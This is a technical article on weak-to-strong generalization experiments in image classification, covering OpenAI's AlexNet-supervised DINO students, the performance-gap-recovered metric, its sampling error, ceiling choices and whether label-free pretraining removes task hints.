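# Weak-to-strong generalization on ImageNet: AlexNet supervisors, self-supervised vision students and the experiments that followed

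## Background: models, data and the measure of recovered performance

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a machine learning model learns a task from the labels of a less accurate model and becomes more accurate than that model. The labelling model is the weak supervisor, and the learner is the strong student. The student learns from both correct and incorrect labels, with no indication of which are which. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI named the phenomenon in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). Most of their experiments used language models, but one short experiment in an appendix used photographs, and the research on images grew out of it.

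Research on weak-to-strong generalization grew out of a worry that people will be unable to reliably supervise models more capable than they are. Developers steer today's models largely by having people rate outputs and training the models to produce more of what gets high ratings. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. Burns and colleagues give the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no rater could reliably check for safety or for faithfulness to the request. The raters would then be giving the model partly wrong labels. Since nobody had a superhuman system to experiment on, Burns and colleagues proposed using a weak model in place of the human supervisor and a stronger model in place of the superhuman system. The experiment can use any pair of weaker and stronger models on any task with known answers, and it needs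 no human labellers.

Training pushes the student to reproduce the weak labels, including their errors, and a student that reproduced them perfectly would be exactly as accurate as its supervisor. But a strong student has usually been through pretraining, an earlier and much larger round of training on other data, so it may already represent the distinctions the task requires. In that case, the weak labels only need to indicate which ones to use, and the student could become more accurate than its supervisor.

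Burns and colleagues name two ways in which the stand-in may be easier than the real problem. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so they may copy human errors more readily than today's student models copy the errors of a small model. Language models have also been trained on much human-level work on the tasks tested, which may make those abilities easier to draw out than abilities no human has shown. OpenAI's image experiment was a first attempt to remove the second problem, since its students had seen no class labels in pretraining.

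### Three runs and one ratio

An experiment of this kind takes three training runs. Researchers first train the weak supervisor on correct labels, then use it to label new examples. They don't reuse its training examples because a network can memorise those answers, which would make its labels far more accurate than they would be on new examples. In the second run, the strong student trains on the weak labels. In the third, the same student trains on correct labels for the same examples, which gives the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the student could do with good supervision. The researchers then test all three models against correct labels. The last column of the table gives invented figures.

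| Run | Model | Labels used in training | Name of the result | Invented accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weak supervisor | Correct | Weak accuracy | 60% |
| 2 | Strong student | The supervisor's | Weak-to-strong accuracy | 70% |
| 3 | Strong student | Correct | Strong ceiling | 80% |

Burns and colleagues condense the three results into one number, the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong accuracy} - \text{weak accuracy}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak accuracy}}$$

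With the invented figures, the student gains 10 of a possible 20 points over its supervisor, so PGR is 10/20, or 50%. A PGR of 0 means the student only matches its supervisor, and 100% means it does as well as a student trained on correct labels. PGR is negative if the student does worse than its supervisor, and it exceeds 100% if the student does better with weak labels than with correct ones.

PGR depends on the ceiling as much as on the student. Suppose a second student learns from the same 60% supervisor, reaches 75%, and has a ceiling of 100%. It is more accurate than the first student, but its PGR is lower, at 15/40, or 37.5%. OpenAI's two image students show the same reversal. PGR also becomes unstable when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is narrow. A one-point error in measuring the student's accuracy shifts PGR by 5 percentage points when the gap is 20 points, and by 25 when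 it is 4 points. A PGR is therefore hard to interpret without the three accuracies behind it. It can also be calculated only in experiments, because the third run uses correct labels, which nobody would have for a task beyond human judgement.

### The images and the networks

ImageNet is a collection of photographs with category labels. Its builders gathered pictures from Flickr and search engines and paid crowdworkers to check them (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). The full collection had passed 14 million images by 2014. Experiments nearly always use the part made for an annual competition, which has 1,000 categories, and "ImageNet" below means that part. It contains 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Vision Superalignment*). Each image has exactly one correct label, whatever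 else it shows.

The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the percentage of images for which the model's first choice is the correct category. Random guessing would score 0.1%. Competition results more often used top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right category is among the model's five best guesses. According to *Ristretto* (2016), a thesis on reducing the resources image networks need to run, this is because some categories are hard even for people to tell apart. The two measures can differ widely for the same network. All ImageNet accuracies below are top-1 unless stated otherwise.

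Three kinds of network recur in the experiments:

- AlexNet is a convolutional network, meaning that it slides small learned filters across the image to pick out edges, textures and then larger shapes. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built it at the University of Toronto, and it won the 2012 competition with a top-5 error of 16.4%. The winner two years earlier, which did not use deep learning, had an error of 28.2%, as the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) records. Sutskever was later one of the authors of OpenAI's weak-to-strong study.
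- ResNet-50 is a 50-layer convolutional network of the residual type, in which shortcut connections carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. This makes very deep networks easier to train. A residual network won in 2015 with a top-5 error of 3.57%, below the roughly 5% of a trained human.
- A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and treats them as a sequence, much as a language model treats words, so that every patch can draw on information from every other. The version in OpenAI's experiment, ViT-B/8, is of the "base" size and uses patches 8 pixels wide.

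"Weak" here refers to accuracy rather than size. AlexNet has about 60 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while ResNet-50 has 26 million. The AlexNet that OpenAI used as a supervisor had an accuracy of 56.6%. ResNet-50 reaches 76.0% when trained on ImageNet's correct labels, according to the comparison in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (Xie, Luong and colleagues, 2019).

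### Linear probes, fine-tuning and two kinds of label

A pretrained network turns an image into a list of numbers called features. Researchers can adapt the network to a new task in two ways. With a linear probe, they freeze the network and train a single layer on top that scores each category by a weighted sum of the features. With fine-tuning, they continue training the network's weights, which changes the features.

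The choice between probing and fine-tuning affects what PGR measures. A probe can only use distinctions that the frozen features already express linearly, so its ceiling is often lower. On a set of language tasks with correct labels, Burns and colleagues found an average accuracy of 72% for probes and 82% for fine-tuning. A probe with a PGR of 50% has closed half the gap between the supervisor and the probe's own ceiling, but the network might be capable of more. Probes are much faster to train, though, and Burns and colleagues saw broadly the same trends with both methods on text. They used only probes in the image experiment.

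Labels also come in two forms. A hard label names one category. A soft label gives a probability for every category: 0.6 for tabby cat, 0.3 for lynx and 0.1 for fox, say. In either case the student usually trains on cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the student puts less probability where the label puts more:

$$H(q,p) = -\sum_{k} q(k)\,\log p(k)$$

Here $q(k)$ is the label's probability for category $k$ and $p(k)$ is the student's. For a hard label, the sum reduces to $-\log p(k)$, where $k$ is the labeled category. Naive training applies this loss to the weak labels without correcting for their errors.

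A soft label from a weak supervisor can be useful even when its top choice is wrong. If the animal in the example is really a lynx, the hard label is just "tabby cat", while the soft label still gives the correct class a probability of 0.3. Improvement over the supervisor is therefore more surprising with hard labels than with soft ones.

### Students and teachers before 2023

Researchers were training image classifiers on the outputs of other classifiers long before they studied weak-to-strong generalization, but originally the teacher was the stronger model. In knowledge distillation, a large, accurate teacher trains a small student that takes less computation to run. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, argued that much of what a student can learn from its teacher is in the probabilities the teacher gives to wrong answers. For example, a picture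 of a BMW has a very small chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but a much smaller chance of being mistaken for a carrot. They made these small probabilities more visible by raising the "temperature", a number that divides the teacher's scores before they become probabilities, which flattens the distribution. On handwritten digits, their large network made 67 test errors, and a smaller one trained only on the correct labels made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large network's softened probabilities, it made 74.

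Three years later, in *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) found that students could outperform their teachers. They trained a network, then trained a new network with the same architecture on the first one's outputs. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, one teacher had a test error of 17.69%, while its "born-again" student, trained only on the teacher's outputs, had 16.69%. The improvement was less consistent on the easier CIFAR-10, where some of the largest networks got slightly worse.

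Furlanello and colleagues also tried teachers clearly weaker than the student. The weakest, a small residual network, had an accuracy of about 70%. A student with a stronger architecture reached 75% when trained on this teacher's outputs, compared with 82% when trained on the correct labels. That is a PGR of about 41%, close to what OpenAI later reported for one of its image students. The resemblance is partly superficial, because these teachers gave their outputs on the same images they had trained on, and Furlanello and colleagues remark that teachers generally reach 100% accuracy on the CIFAR training sets. Such a teacher's top prediction is the correct label, so the student receives that information even if it never sees the original labels. It is unclear how far this holds for the weakest teacher, since a network that small may well have fitted its training set less completely.

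Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization*, reversed distillation on purpose. On CIFAR-100 they let MobileNetV2, a compact network with 68.38% accuracy, teach a ResNet-18 that scored 75.87% without a teacher. The ResNet-18 rose to 77.28%. Even a teacher that had trained for a single pass over the data, and was right 15.48% of the time, raised MobileNetV2 by 2.27 points. The student's loss in these experiments was

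$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,H(q,p) + \alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^{t}_{\tau},\,p_{\tau})$$

The first term compares the student with the correct label $q$. The second measures how far the student's distribution lies from the teacher's at temperature $\tau$, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. If the teacher's distribution is uniform, the formula becomes label smoothing, a standard technique that moves a little probability from the correct category to all the others to keep a network from becoming overconfident. Yuan and colleagues concluded that a poor teacher helps largely in this way, since its outputs are close to uniform at a high temperature. Their explanation fits their results, but the student learned mostly from the correct labels. The experiments tested whether a weak teacher can add something to correct labels, not whether it can replace them.

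Xie and colleagues, at Google and Carnegie Mellon University, applied the idea to full-size ImageNet with a method called Noisy Student. A teacher trained on ImageNet labels some 300 million further images, which the researchers filter by the teacher's confidence. A student at least as large as the teacher then trains on both the correct labels and the new ones. The researchers randomly distort the images and switch off random parts of the student network to make its task harder. The student then becomes the teacher for the next round. After three rounds the largest network reached 88.4% accuracy, a record at the time, compared with 85.5% for the same network without the method.

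Some of the smaller tests in that study come closer to the later question. A teacher with 77.3% accuracy produced a student of the next size up that reached 79.5%, slightly more than the 79.2% the larger network got when trained on correct labels alone. But when Xie and colleagues trained a student of the teacher's own size only on the teacher's labels, it reached 72.6%, below its teacher. They attributed this to the extra images, which differ from ImageNet's own.

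Later researchers have interpreted this history differently. Guo and colleagues treat the born-again networks and Noisy Student as steps toward weak-to-strong generalization. Liu and Alahi (2024), in *Co-Supervised Learning*, regard reversed distillation as an earlier study of the same phenomenon, but they find it particularly striking that the phenomenon appears with hard labels. They do so reasonably, because a hard label puts all its probability on one class and so cannot act as label smoothing. Burns and colleagues stress the differences from their own work. In the experiments of Furlanello and of Xie, the student had access to correct labels and started from random weights, so it learned everything it knew about images during the experiment. Burns and colleagues' student already had features from pretraining, and they intended the gap between it and the supervisor to be very large.

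## The first experiment, December 2023: AlexNet labels for DINO students

For their image experiment, Burns and colleagues needed students that had learned a lot about photographs without seeing category labels. They chose a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/8, both pretrained with a method called DINO, and used AlexNet to supervise them.

### How DINO trains a network

*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, a form of distillation without labels. It uses two copies of one network instead of a finished teacher. The training program cuts several crops from each photograph, two large and the rest small, and randomly alters their colours and sharpness. The first copy processes all the crops and the second only the large ones. The program then adjusts the first copy so that its output for one crop comes closer to the second copy's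 output for a different crop of the same photograph. A small crop might contain only a dog's ear and a large one most of the dog, so the outputs can match only if they depend on something the two crops have in common.

The second copy's weights are a running average of the first copy's, so they change slowly. Both copies output a probability distribution over 65,536 positions with no assigned meaning. The copies could match perfectly by giving the same output for every photograph, but two corrections to the second copy's output prevent this. Subtracting a running average of its outputs keeps any single position from dominating, and sharpening the distribution keeps it from becoming uniform.

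Caron and colleagues used DINO to train ResNet-50 and ViT-B/8 on ImageNet's training photographs without the labels, then discarded the output layers. Without those layers, ResNet-50 turns a photograph into 2,048 features and ViT-B/8 turns it into 768. A classifier on top of these features still needs labels to learn which features go with which category.

### The protocol

The experiment has six steps:

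1. AlexNet, already trained on ImageNet's training set with correct labels, labels the 50,000 validation images.
2. The frozen DINO network turns the same images into features.
3. The researchers set aside 10,000 of the images for testing and keep 40,000 for training.
4. A linear probe trains on the features of the 40,000 images and AlexNet's labels for them.
5. A second probe of the same kind trains on the same features and the correct labels. This gives the strong ceiling.
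6. The researchers test both probes on the 10,000 remaining images, against the correct labels.

ImageNet's validation set is normally used only for testing. Here it also supplies the student's training images, because AlexNet was trained on the training set. This also keeps the experiment small, since the probes train on 40,000 images, about 40 per category, whereas AlexNet trained on 1.28 million. At 56.6% accuracy, AlexNet's top prediction is right for about 22,600 of the 40,000 images and wrong for the other 17,400.

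Burns and colleagues trained the probes with Adam, a training algorithm that adapts the step size for each weight, at a learning rate of 0.001 and with 128 images per update. The ResNet-50 probe trained for 20 epochs (passes through the 40,000 images), or about 6,300 updates, and the ViT-B/8 probe for 5, or about 1,600. With 1,000 categories, the ResNet-50 probe has about 2 million weights (2,048 features per category) and the ViT-B/8 probe has about 770,000 (768 per category). Both have many more weights than training images, so they can learn some of AlexNet's mistakes along with its correct answers.

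### The published results

The ResNet-50 student reached 60.7%, with a ceiling of 63.7%. The ViT-B/8 student reached 64.2%, with a ceiling of 74.9%. The PGRs follow from these figures and AlexNet's 56.6%:

$$\text{ResNet-50:}\quad \frac{60.7-56.6}{63.7-56.6}=\frac{4.1}{7.1}\approx 58\%$$

$$\text{ViT-B/8:}\quad \frac{64.2-56.6}{74.9-56.6}=\frac{7.6}{18.3}\approx 42\%$$

Burns and colleagues give them as 57.8% and 41.5%.

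The ViT-B/8 student is 3.5 points more accurate than the ResNet-50 student and gained almost twice as much over AlexNet, but its PGR is lower because its ceiling is much higher. It ended 10.7 points below that ceiling, while the ResNet-50 student ended 3.0 points below its own. PGR is more useful for comparing training methods on one pair of models than for comparing students.

Burns and colleagues summarized the results as a PGR on the order of 50%. They concluded that weak-to-strong generalization extends beyond language and can occur when pretraining prepares the student for the task only indirectly. For images, they reported only naive training, not the confidence loss or the other methods they tried on text.

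### The released code

Burns and colleagues also released code for the study, including a separate part by Pavel Izmailov, one of the lead authors, for the image experiment. The accompanying notes list results that differ from the paper's. The code's PGRs in this table are calculated from the accuracies in those notes.

| Student | Source | AlexNet | Weak-to-strong accuracy | Strong ceiling | PGR |
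|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Paper | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Released code | 56.6% | 61.9% | 64.5% | 67% |
| ViT-B/8 | Paper | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |
| ViT-B/8 | Released code | 56.6% | 66.6% | 74.0% | 57% |

The program starts with a pretrained AlexNet from the public model collection of PyTorch, a machine learning library. It shrinks each validation image and keeps the central square of 224 by 224 pixels, without using the random crops and flips that often help image classifiers. AlexNet's labels are soft, meaning the student receives all 1,000 probabilities. The program computes the DINO features once and stores them, so only the small probe has to run in each epoch.

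The program then shuffles the images, splits them 40,000 to 10,000 and trains the probe on cross-entropy. The learning rate follows a cosine schedule:

$$\eta_t = \frac{\eta_0}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

Here $\eta_0$ is the initial rate of 0.001, $t$ is the number of updates so far and $T$ is the total number. The rate is 0.0005 at the halfway point and falls to zero at the end, so the last updates change the probe very little.

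After every epoch, the program logs the student's accuracy on the 10,000 test images, measured against the correct labels, and its agreement with the supervisor. Agreement is the percentage of images for which the student and AlexNet make the same first choice. The final result is the accuracy after the last epoch, even if an earlier epoch was better. The notes list only accuracies, but the ViT-B/8 student, at 66.6%, must differ from AlexNet on at least about 10% of images because its accuracy is about 10 percentage points higher, and it may well differ on many more.

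The code does not reproduce the paper's experiment exactly. Burns and colleagues warn that the code for the study as a whole uses somewhat different settings from the paper, and that the image results may vary because of randomness. One difference is that the code trains the probe on batches of 100 images and uses batches of 128 only for labelling and feature extraction. Other settings may differ too, since the paper doesn't specify the form of AlexNet's labels or a learning-rate schedule for the image experiment. The published figures are not enough to determine which setting, if any, is responsible for the different results.

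For ViT-B/8, PGR is 16 percentage points higher with the code than in the paper. Most of the increase comes from the student's higher accuracy, which alone would raise PGR from 41.5% to about 55%. The slightly lower ceiling adds the rest. For ResNet-50, the student's higher accuracy alone would bring PGR to about 75%, but the higher ceiling lowers it to 67%.

Other researchers' runs with ViT-B/8 are closer to the code's result than to the paper's. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) reports a weak-to-strong accuracy of 66.8%, averaged over ten runs. With its AlexNet at 54.9% and its ceiling at 74.5%, that is a PGR of about 61%. A ViT-B/8 student in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) also ended above 64.2%, with a different loss for the probe. The released code reaches 66.6% with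 ordinary cross-entropy, so beating 64.2% isn't enough to show that a new method helps. Comparing the method with naive training rerun in the same code is safer.

Liu and Alahi built on the released image code for their experiments with several supervisors. In their ImageNet tests, they kept the split of 40,000 and 10,000 images but averaged over three random seeds. Burns and colleagues give a single figure for each student and don't indicate how much it varies between runs.

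### Sampling error

Some variation is unavoidable with 10,000 test images. If a classifier's true accuracy is $a$ and the test set has $n$ images, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

For the ResNet-50 student this gives $\sqrt{0.607\times 0.393/10{,}000}$, or about 0.5 percentage points. The student's lead of 4.1 points over AlexNet is more than seven times the standard error of the difference, and the ViT-B/8 student's lead is larger. Chance in the choice of test images therefore cannot explain the main finding that both students outperform their supervisor.

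PGR is much less certain. For ResNet-50, dividing by the gap of 7.1 points turns a standard error of 0.5 points into one of about 7 PGR points, so a 95% interval would run from roughly 44% to 71%. For ViT-B/8, whose gap is 18.3 points, the standard error is under 3 PGR points.

These estimates consider only the student's accuracy, but the other two accuracies have errors as well. If $s$ is the student's accuracy, $c$ the ceiling and $w$ the weak accuracy, small errors in the three combine as follows:

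$$\Delta\text{PGR}\approx\frac{\Delta s-\text{PGR}\cdot\Delta c-(1-\text{PGR})\cdot\Delta w}{c-w}$$

For ResNet-50, overestimating the student's accuracy by one point raises PGR by 14 points. Overestimating the ceiling by one point lowers PGR by 8 points, and overestimating AlexNet's accuracy by one point lowers it by 6. Errors in the student's accuracy and the ceiling partly cancel if the two probes tend to fail on the same images, which is likely, since both use the same features.

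If all three errors are equal, they cancel completely, so a test set that happened to be slightly easy for all the models would not affect PGR if every model were tested on it. The released code, however, measures AlexNet on all 50,000 validation images and the probes on only 10,000. If those 10,000 images were half a point easier than average for every model, the student's and ceiling's accuracies would each rise by half a point while AlexNet's stayed the same, and the ResNet-50's PGR would come out about 3 points too high.

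Sampling error also affects the comparison between the two students. In the paper, their PGRs differ by 16 points, a little more than two standard errors if the errors are independent. With the released code, they differ by about 10 points, or one and a half standard errors. ResNet-50 has the higher PGR both times, but these results are fairly weak evidence that its true PGR is higher.

Three of the four differences in the table between the paper's results and the code's are small enough to be chance (1.2 points for the ResNet-50 student, 0.8 for its ceiling and 0.9 for the ViT-B/8 ceiling). Two measurements of the same accuracy on separate samples of 10,000 images should differ with a standard error of about 0.7 points, or less if the samples overlap. The ViT-B/8 student's difference of 2.4 points is more than three standard errors, which the choice of test images can't plausibly explain,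 so something in the training must have differed.

### Epochs and learning rates

The number of epochs could affect PGR. When Burns and colleagues trained linear probes on text, they decided when to stop by the student's agreement with the weak labels on a separate validation set, a rule that needs no correct labels. For images, they describe no such set and report fixed numbers of epochs, 20 in one case and 5 in the other, without explaining the choice. The released code defaults to 10.

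Because the code prints test accuracy after each epoch, a researcher could choose the number of epochs that gives the best test result. That would slightly inflate the student's measured accuracy and let correct labels influence its training. Nothing indicates that Burns and colleagues chose their epoch counts this way, but they acknowledge checking their methods against correct labels many times during the study. As a safeguard, they held back their largest language model and about half of the language tasks until the end. They describe no similar safeguard for the image experiments.

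Burns and colleagues found that stopping training at the best test accuracy raised PGR in one of their language tasks, predicting which chatbot answer people prefer. Caron and colleagues report that the accuracy of linear probes on self-supervised features varies widely with the learning rate. The two probes in the image experiment may also respond differently to the same settings. The ceiling probe trains on correct labels, but longer training on AlexNet's labels also fits the student probe to AlexNet's errors. A schedule that suits the ceiling may therefore be too long for the student. Burns and colleagues report only one schedule per student, so the size of this effect on their PGRs is unknown.

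### A ceiling from 40,000 labels or from 1.28 million

Burns and colleagues describe the strong ceiling as intuitively corresponding to "everything the strong model knows". A probe that has seen 40 labels per category falls well short of that. Caron and colleagues trained probes on the full training set, with 32 times as many labels, and reached 75.3% with ResNet-50 and 80.1% with ViT-B/8. These accuracies are 11.6 and 5.2 points above the ceilings in the weak-to-strong paper. Putting them in the place of the original ceilings changes PGR considerably:

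| Student | Source of student's accuracy | PGR with 40,000-label ceiling | PGR with full-training-set ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Paper | 57.8% | 22% |
| ResNet-50 | Released code | 67% | 28% |
| ViT-B/8 | Paper | 41.5% | 32% |
| ViT-B/8 | Released code | 57% | 43% |

With the higher ceilings, every PGR is below 50% and ViT-B/8 recovers a larger share of its gap than the ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's advantage in the original results thus depends on its low ceiling. When the ceiling comes from the full training set, the ResNet-50's gap to AlexNet grows from 7.1 to 18.7 points, while ViT-B/8's grows only from 18.3 to 23.5.

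The two kinds of ceiling differ in more than the number of labels. Caron and colleagues trained their probes for 100 epochs in batches of 1,024 images, using stochastic gradient descent, a simpler algorithm than Adam. They tried a range of learning rates for each network and randomly cropped and flipped the training images. For the larger vision transformers, they also gave the probe the average of the image patches' features, which doubled its input to 1,536 numbers. This addition probably matters little, since it raised the accuracy of ViT-B/16, a version with larger patches, only from 78.0% to 78.2%.

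To help separate the effect of the number of labels from other differences, we can use another test by Caron and colleagues, who trained linear classifiers on stored ResNet-50 features without random cropping or flipping, much as the released weak-to-strong code does. Accuracy was 55.1% with 1% of the training labels, 67.8% with 10% and 72.1% with all of them. The 40,000 labels in the weak-to-strong experiment are equivalent to about 3% of the training set, and its ceiling of 63.7% falls between the 1% and 10% results, as expected. Most of the gap between 63.7% and 75.3% therefore seems to come from the shortage of labels. The better training recipe accounts for perhaps 3 points.

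With the 40,000-label ceiling, both probes are trained on the same images, so PGR indicates how much of the possible gain remains despite AlexNet's errors. This is the standard definition and the fairer test of weak supervision. The full-training-set ceiling is closer to what a linear probe can achieve with DINO features when labels are plentiful. Fine-tuning the networks can raise accuracy further, as it did for Caron and colleagues' ViT-B/16, which reached 82.8% compared with 78.2% for the probe.

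Even the 40,000-label comparison is not perfectly controlled in the released code. The student trains on AlexNet's soft labels and the ceiling probe trains on hard labels, so the two runs differ in the form of the labels as well as their correctness. As in distillation, the soft labels may help the student by passing on some of what AlexNet learned from 1.28 million labelled images, which would raise the student's accuracy relative to its ceiling.

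The full-training-set comparison is biased in the other direction because it compares a student trained on 40,000 weak labels with a probe trained on 1.28 million correct ones. AlexNet could label any number of new photographs with very little computation. A student trained on more of these labels might do better than 60.7% or 64.2%, in which case the 22% and 32% in the table would understate what weak supervision can recover.

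## Whether label-free pretraining removes the hint

Burns and colleagues ran the image experiment to address an objection they had raised against their own results on text. Language models are pretrained on large amounts of human writing, which includes people answering questions much like those in the test tasks. For example, their models' pretraining data very probably included simple science questions similar to those in SciQ, one of the 22 language tasks. If a student model was pretrained on examples of people doing a task well, the weak labels may only need to indicate which task is meant. Burns and colleagues call this problem pretraining leakage.

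Two of their side results fit the worry, because in both the pretrained model already had the ability and it was easy to elicit. On many of the seven language tasks, the largest models did about as well with five solved examples in the prompt as after fine-tuning on correct labels. In chess, the pretraining data included games by players rated 1800 or higher, roughly the level of a strong club player. Some students trained on a very weak supervisor's moves solved fewer puzzles than the same model did with no puzzle training.

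A model could not learn superhuman abilities by reading human examples. Burns and colleagues expect such latent abilities to be harder to bring out, which would make their results on text too optimistic. They offered the DINO students, which had seen no labels, as a proof of concept that weak supervision can still work. Nobody can prompt these students either, since their outputs have no assigned meaning. Burns and colleagues therefore consider the experiment free of pretraining leakage. This is true of the labels, but the photographs themselves carry information about the task.

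### How DINO comes to group photographs by category

DINO's loss uses each of the two large crops as a target for all the other crops of the same photograph:

$$\min_{\theta_1}\;\sum_{x\in\{g_1,\,g_2\}}\;\sum_{x'\in V,\;x'\neq x} H\big(P_2(x),\,P_1(x')\big)$$

Here $V$ is the set of crops, $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the large ones, $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the output distributions of the first and second copies of the network, and $\theta_1$ stands for the first copy's weights. With ten small crops, one photograph gives 22 comparisons. The running average that gives the second copy its weights, $\theta_2$, follows this rule after each update:

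$$\theta_2 \leftarrow \lambda\,\theta_2 + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_1$$

The value of $\lambda$ rises from 0.996 at the start of training to 1 at the end. At 0.996, the second copy is roughly an average over the last 250 updates.

Caron and colleagues tested training without each safeguard. When they gave the second copy the same weights as the first, training failed and accuracy stayed at 0.1%, the level of chance. Training also collapsed when they removed either of the two corrections to the second copy's output. With averaged weights, the second copy was more accurate than the first throughout training, so the first always had a slightly better version of itself to match.

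The loss doesn't refer to categories. They probably emerge because different crops of a photograph often show the same object, while colour, sharpness and position change. The 65,536 output positions are also too few for each of the 1.28 million photographs to have its own, which favours similar outputs for similar things. DINO's vision transformers do tend to attend to objects. Caron and colleagues measured how much the regions that received most attention overlapped with hand-drawn object outlines. The overlap was 45.9% for a small DINO transformer and 27.3% for the same architecture trained with labels.

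A nearest-neighbour test shows the grouping more directly. Caron and colleagues stored the features of ImageNet's training images, found the 20 stored images closest to each test image, and classified it by a vote over their labels. The test uses labels only in the vote, so a high score means that photographs of the same category already lay close together. Accuracy was 67.5% for ResNet-50 and 77.4% for ViT-B/8, both well above AlexNet's 56.6%. The ViT-B/8 score was within 3 points of the accuracy of a linear probe trained on all the labels.

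Other label-free methods group categories much less clearly. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) tested a masked autoencoder, a network that learns by filling in hidden parts of images, that had also trained on ImageNet without labels. A linear probe on its features reached 76.6%, but the nearest-neighbour vote reached only 49.4%. How prominent the categories are in a network's features therefore depends heavily on the training method, which people choose.

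### What the photographs give away

DINO trained without labels, but people had built its training set by searching for images of 1,000 categories, such as lynxes, and checking the results. In this sense, the list of categories leaked into pretraining.

ImageNet has about 1,300 training photographs per category, so lynxes are about as common as tabby cats, whereas they would be much rarer in photographs picked at random. Many of the pictures also show one large object near the centre, so two crops of the same picture are likely to share the labelled object. In a street scene, one crop might contain a bus and the other a shop window, and matching them would teach the network less about either.

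The choice of pretraining photographs affects how well a network tells landmarks apart, even without labels. Caron and colleagues pretrained a small vision transformer on 1.2 million pictures of landmarks instead of ImageNet, again without labels, and used its features to search for other pictures of the same Oxford landmark. The search score (mean average precision, which is 100% for a perfect ranking) rose from 41.8% with ImageNet to 51.5% with the landmark pictures, and on a harder version of the test from 13.7% to 24.3%.

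ImageNet's labels also influenced DINO through its designers, Caron and colleagues, who compared variants of the method by their accuracy on ImageNet. In one set of tests, the standard version had a nearest-neighbour accuracy of 72.8%. Leaving out the small crops lowered this to 67.9%, and replacing cross-entropy with squared error lowered it to 52.6%. The rejected variants used no labels either, but their features separated ImageNet's categories less well. The reported accuracies come from ImageNet's validation set, the same 50,000 images later used to train and test the weak-to-strong probes. Oquab and colleagues note that researchers developed most self-supervised methods with ImageNet validation accuracy as a guide. A few design decisions can favour a method that happens to suit this benchmark, though they cannot pass on the labels of individual photographs.

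### DINOv2 and the size of the hint

Later weak-to-strong research also uses DINOv2, the successor to DINO, as a student. DINOv2 keeps DINO's crop-matching task and adds a second one, in which the first copy of the network receives an image with some patches hidden and learns to match the second copy's output for those patches. The largest version has 1.1 billion parameters, about 13 times as many as ViT-B/8.

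DINOv2's training data are tied even more closely to ImageNet. Oquab and colleagues searched over a billion web images for ones similar to those in collections that people had already curated. The search compared image features and used no labels or captions. The training data include all 14.2 million images in ImageNet-22k, the full collection with about 22,000 categories. The search added four similar web images for each of these, and 32 for each training image in the usual 1,000 categories. These make up 112 million of the 142 million images, or 79%. Most of the rest came from similar searches based on landmarks, birds, cars, food and other specialised collections. Oquab and colleagues removed near-duplicates of the test images in their benchmarks, so the network is unlikely to have trained on the test photographs themselves.

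They also ran a comparison that gives some idea of how much the category hint helps. They pretrained their largest network on different sets of images for the same number of updates, then trained linear probes with correct labels. ImageNet-A contains photographs that classifiers tend to mislabel, iNaturalist covers animal and plant species, and Places205 covers types of scene.

| Pretraining images | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | iNaturalist 2018 | Places205 |
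|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-22k | 85.9% | 73.5% | 81.1% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet-22k without the usual 1,000 categories | 85.3% | 70.3% | 80.1% | 66.5% |
| 142 million random web images | 83.3% | 59.4% | 68.0% | 67.2% |
| DINOv2's collection | 85.8% | 73.9% | 82.3% | 67.6% |

Removing the 1,000 categories lowered the ImageNet score by only 0.6 points. This is a mild test, since about 21,000 other categories remained, many of them presumably closely related to the missing ones. Random web images are a harder test because nobody had selected them by category, and using them lowered the score by 2.6 points. Ordinary photographs evidently provide most of what the probe needs for ImageNet. The drop was much larger on ImageNet-A (14 points) and on species (13 points), but there was no drop on scenes. Curation seems to matter most when the images are difficult or the categories are hard to tell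 apart.

These figures may understate the hint in the original experiment. DINO's ViT-B/8 is far smaller and was trained on only 1.28 million photographs, so it may have depended more on their selection. Oquab and colleagues had also tuned their method for nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet, raising it from 74.5% to 82.0% over a series of changes, and the network trained on random images also benefited from that tuning. More importantly, the probes were trained on correct labels, so the table compares weak-to-strong ceilings. The student could recover less of the gap even if the ceiling stayed high. Training probes on AlexNet's labels for each network would show whether that happens.

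### Latent knowledge as the target

Unlabelled data from the task can make weak supervision more effective. Burns and colleagues found this in one of their text experiments, where the student had to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Before giving it weak labels, they trained it to generate all the answers in the dataset, good and bad, without showing it the preferences. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the ceiling model received the same extra training. They concede that some leakage is possible, because people or stronger models had written some of the answers. DINO's pretraining on ImageNet photographs resembles this step and may have raised the image students' PGR in a similar way.

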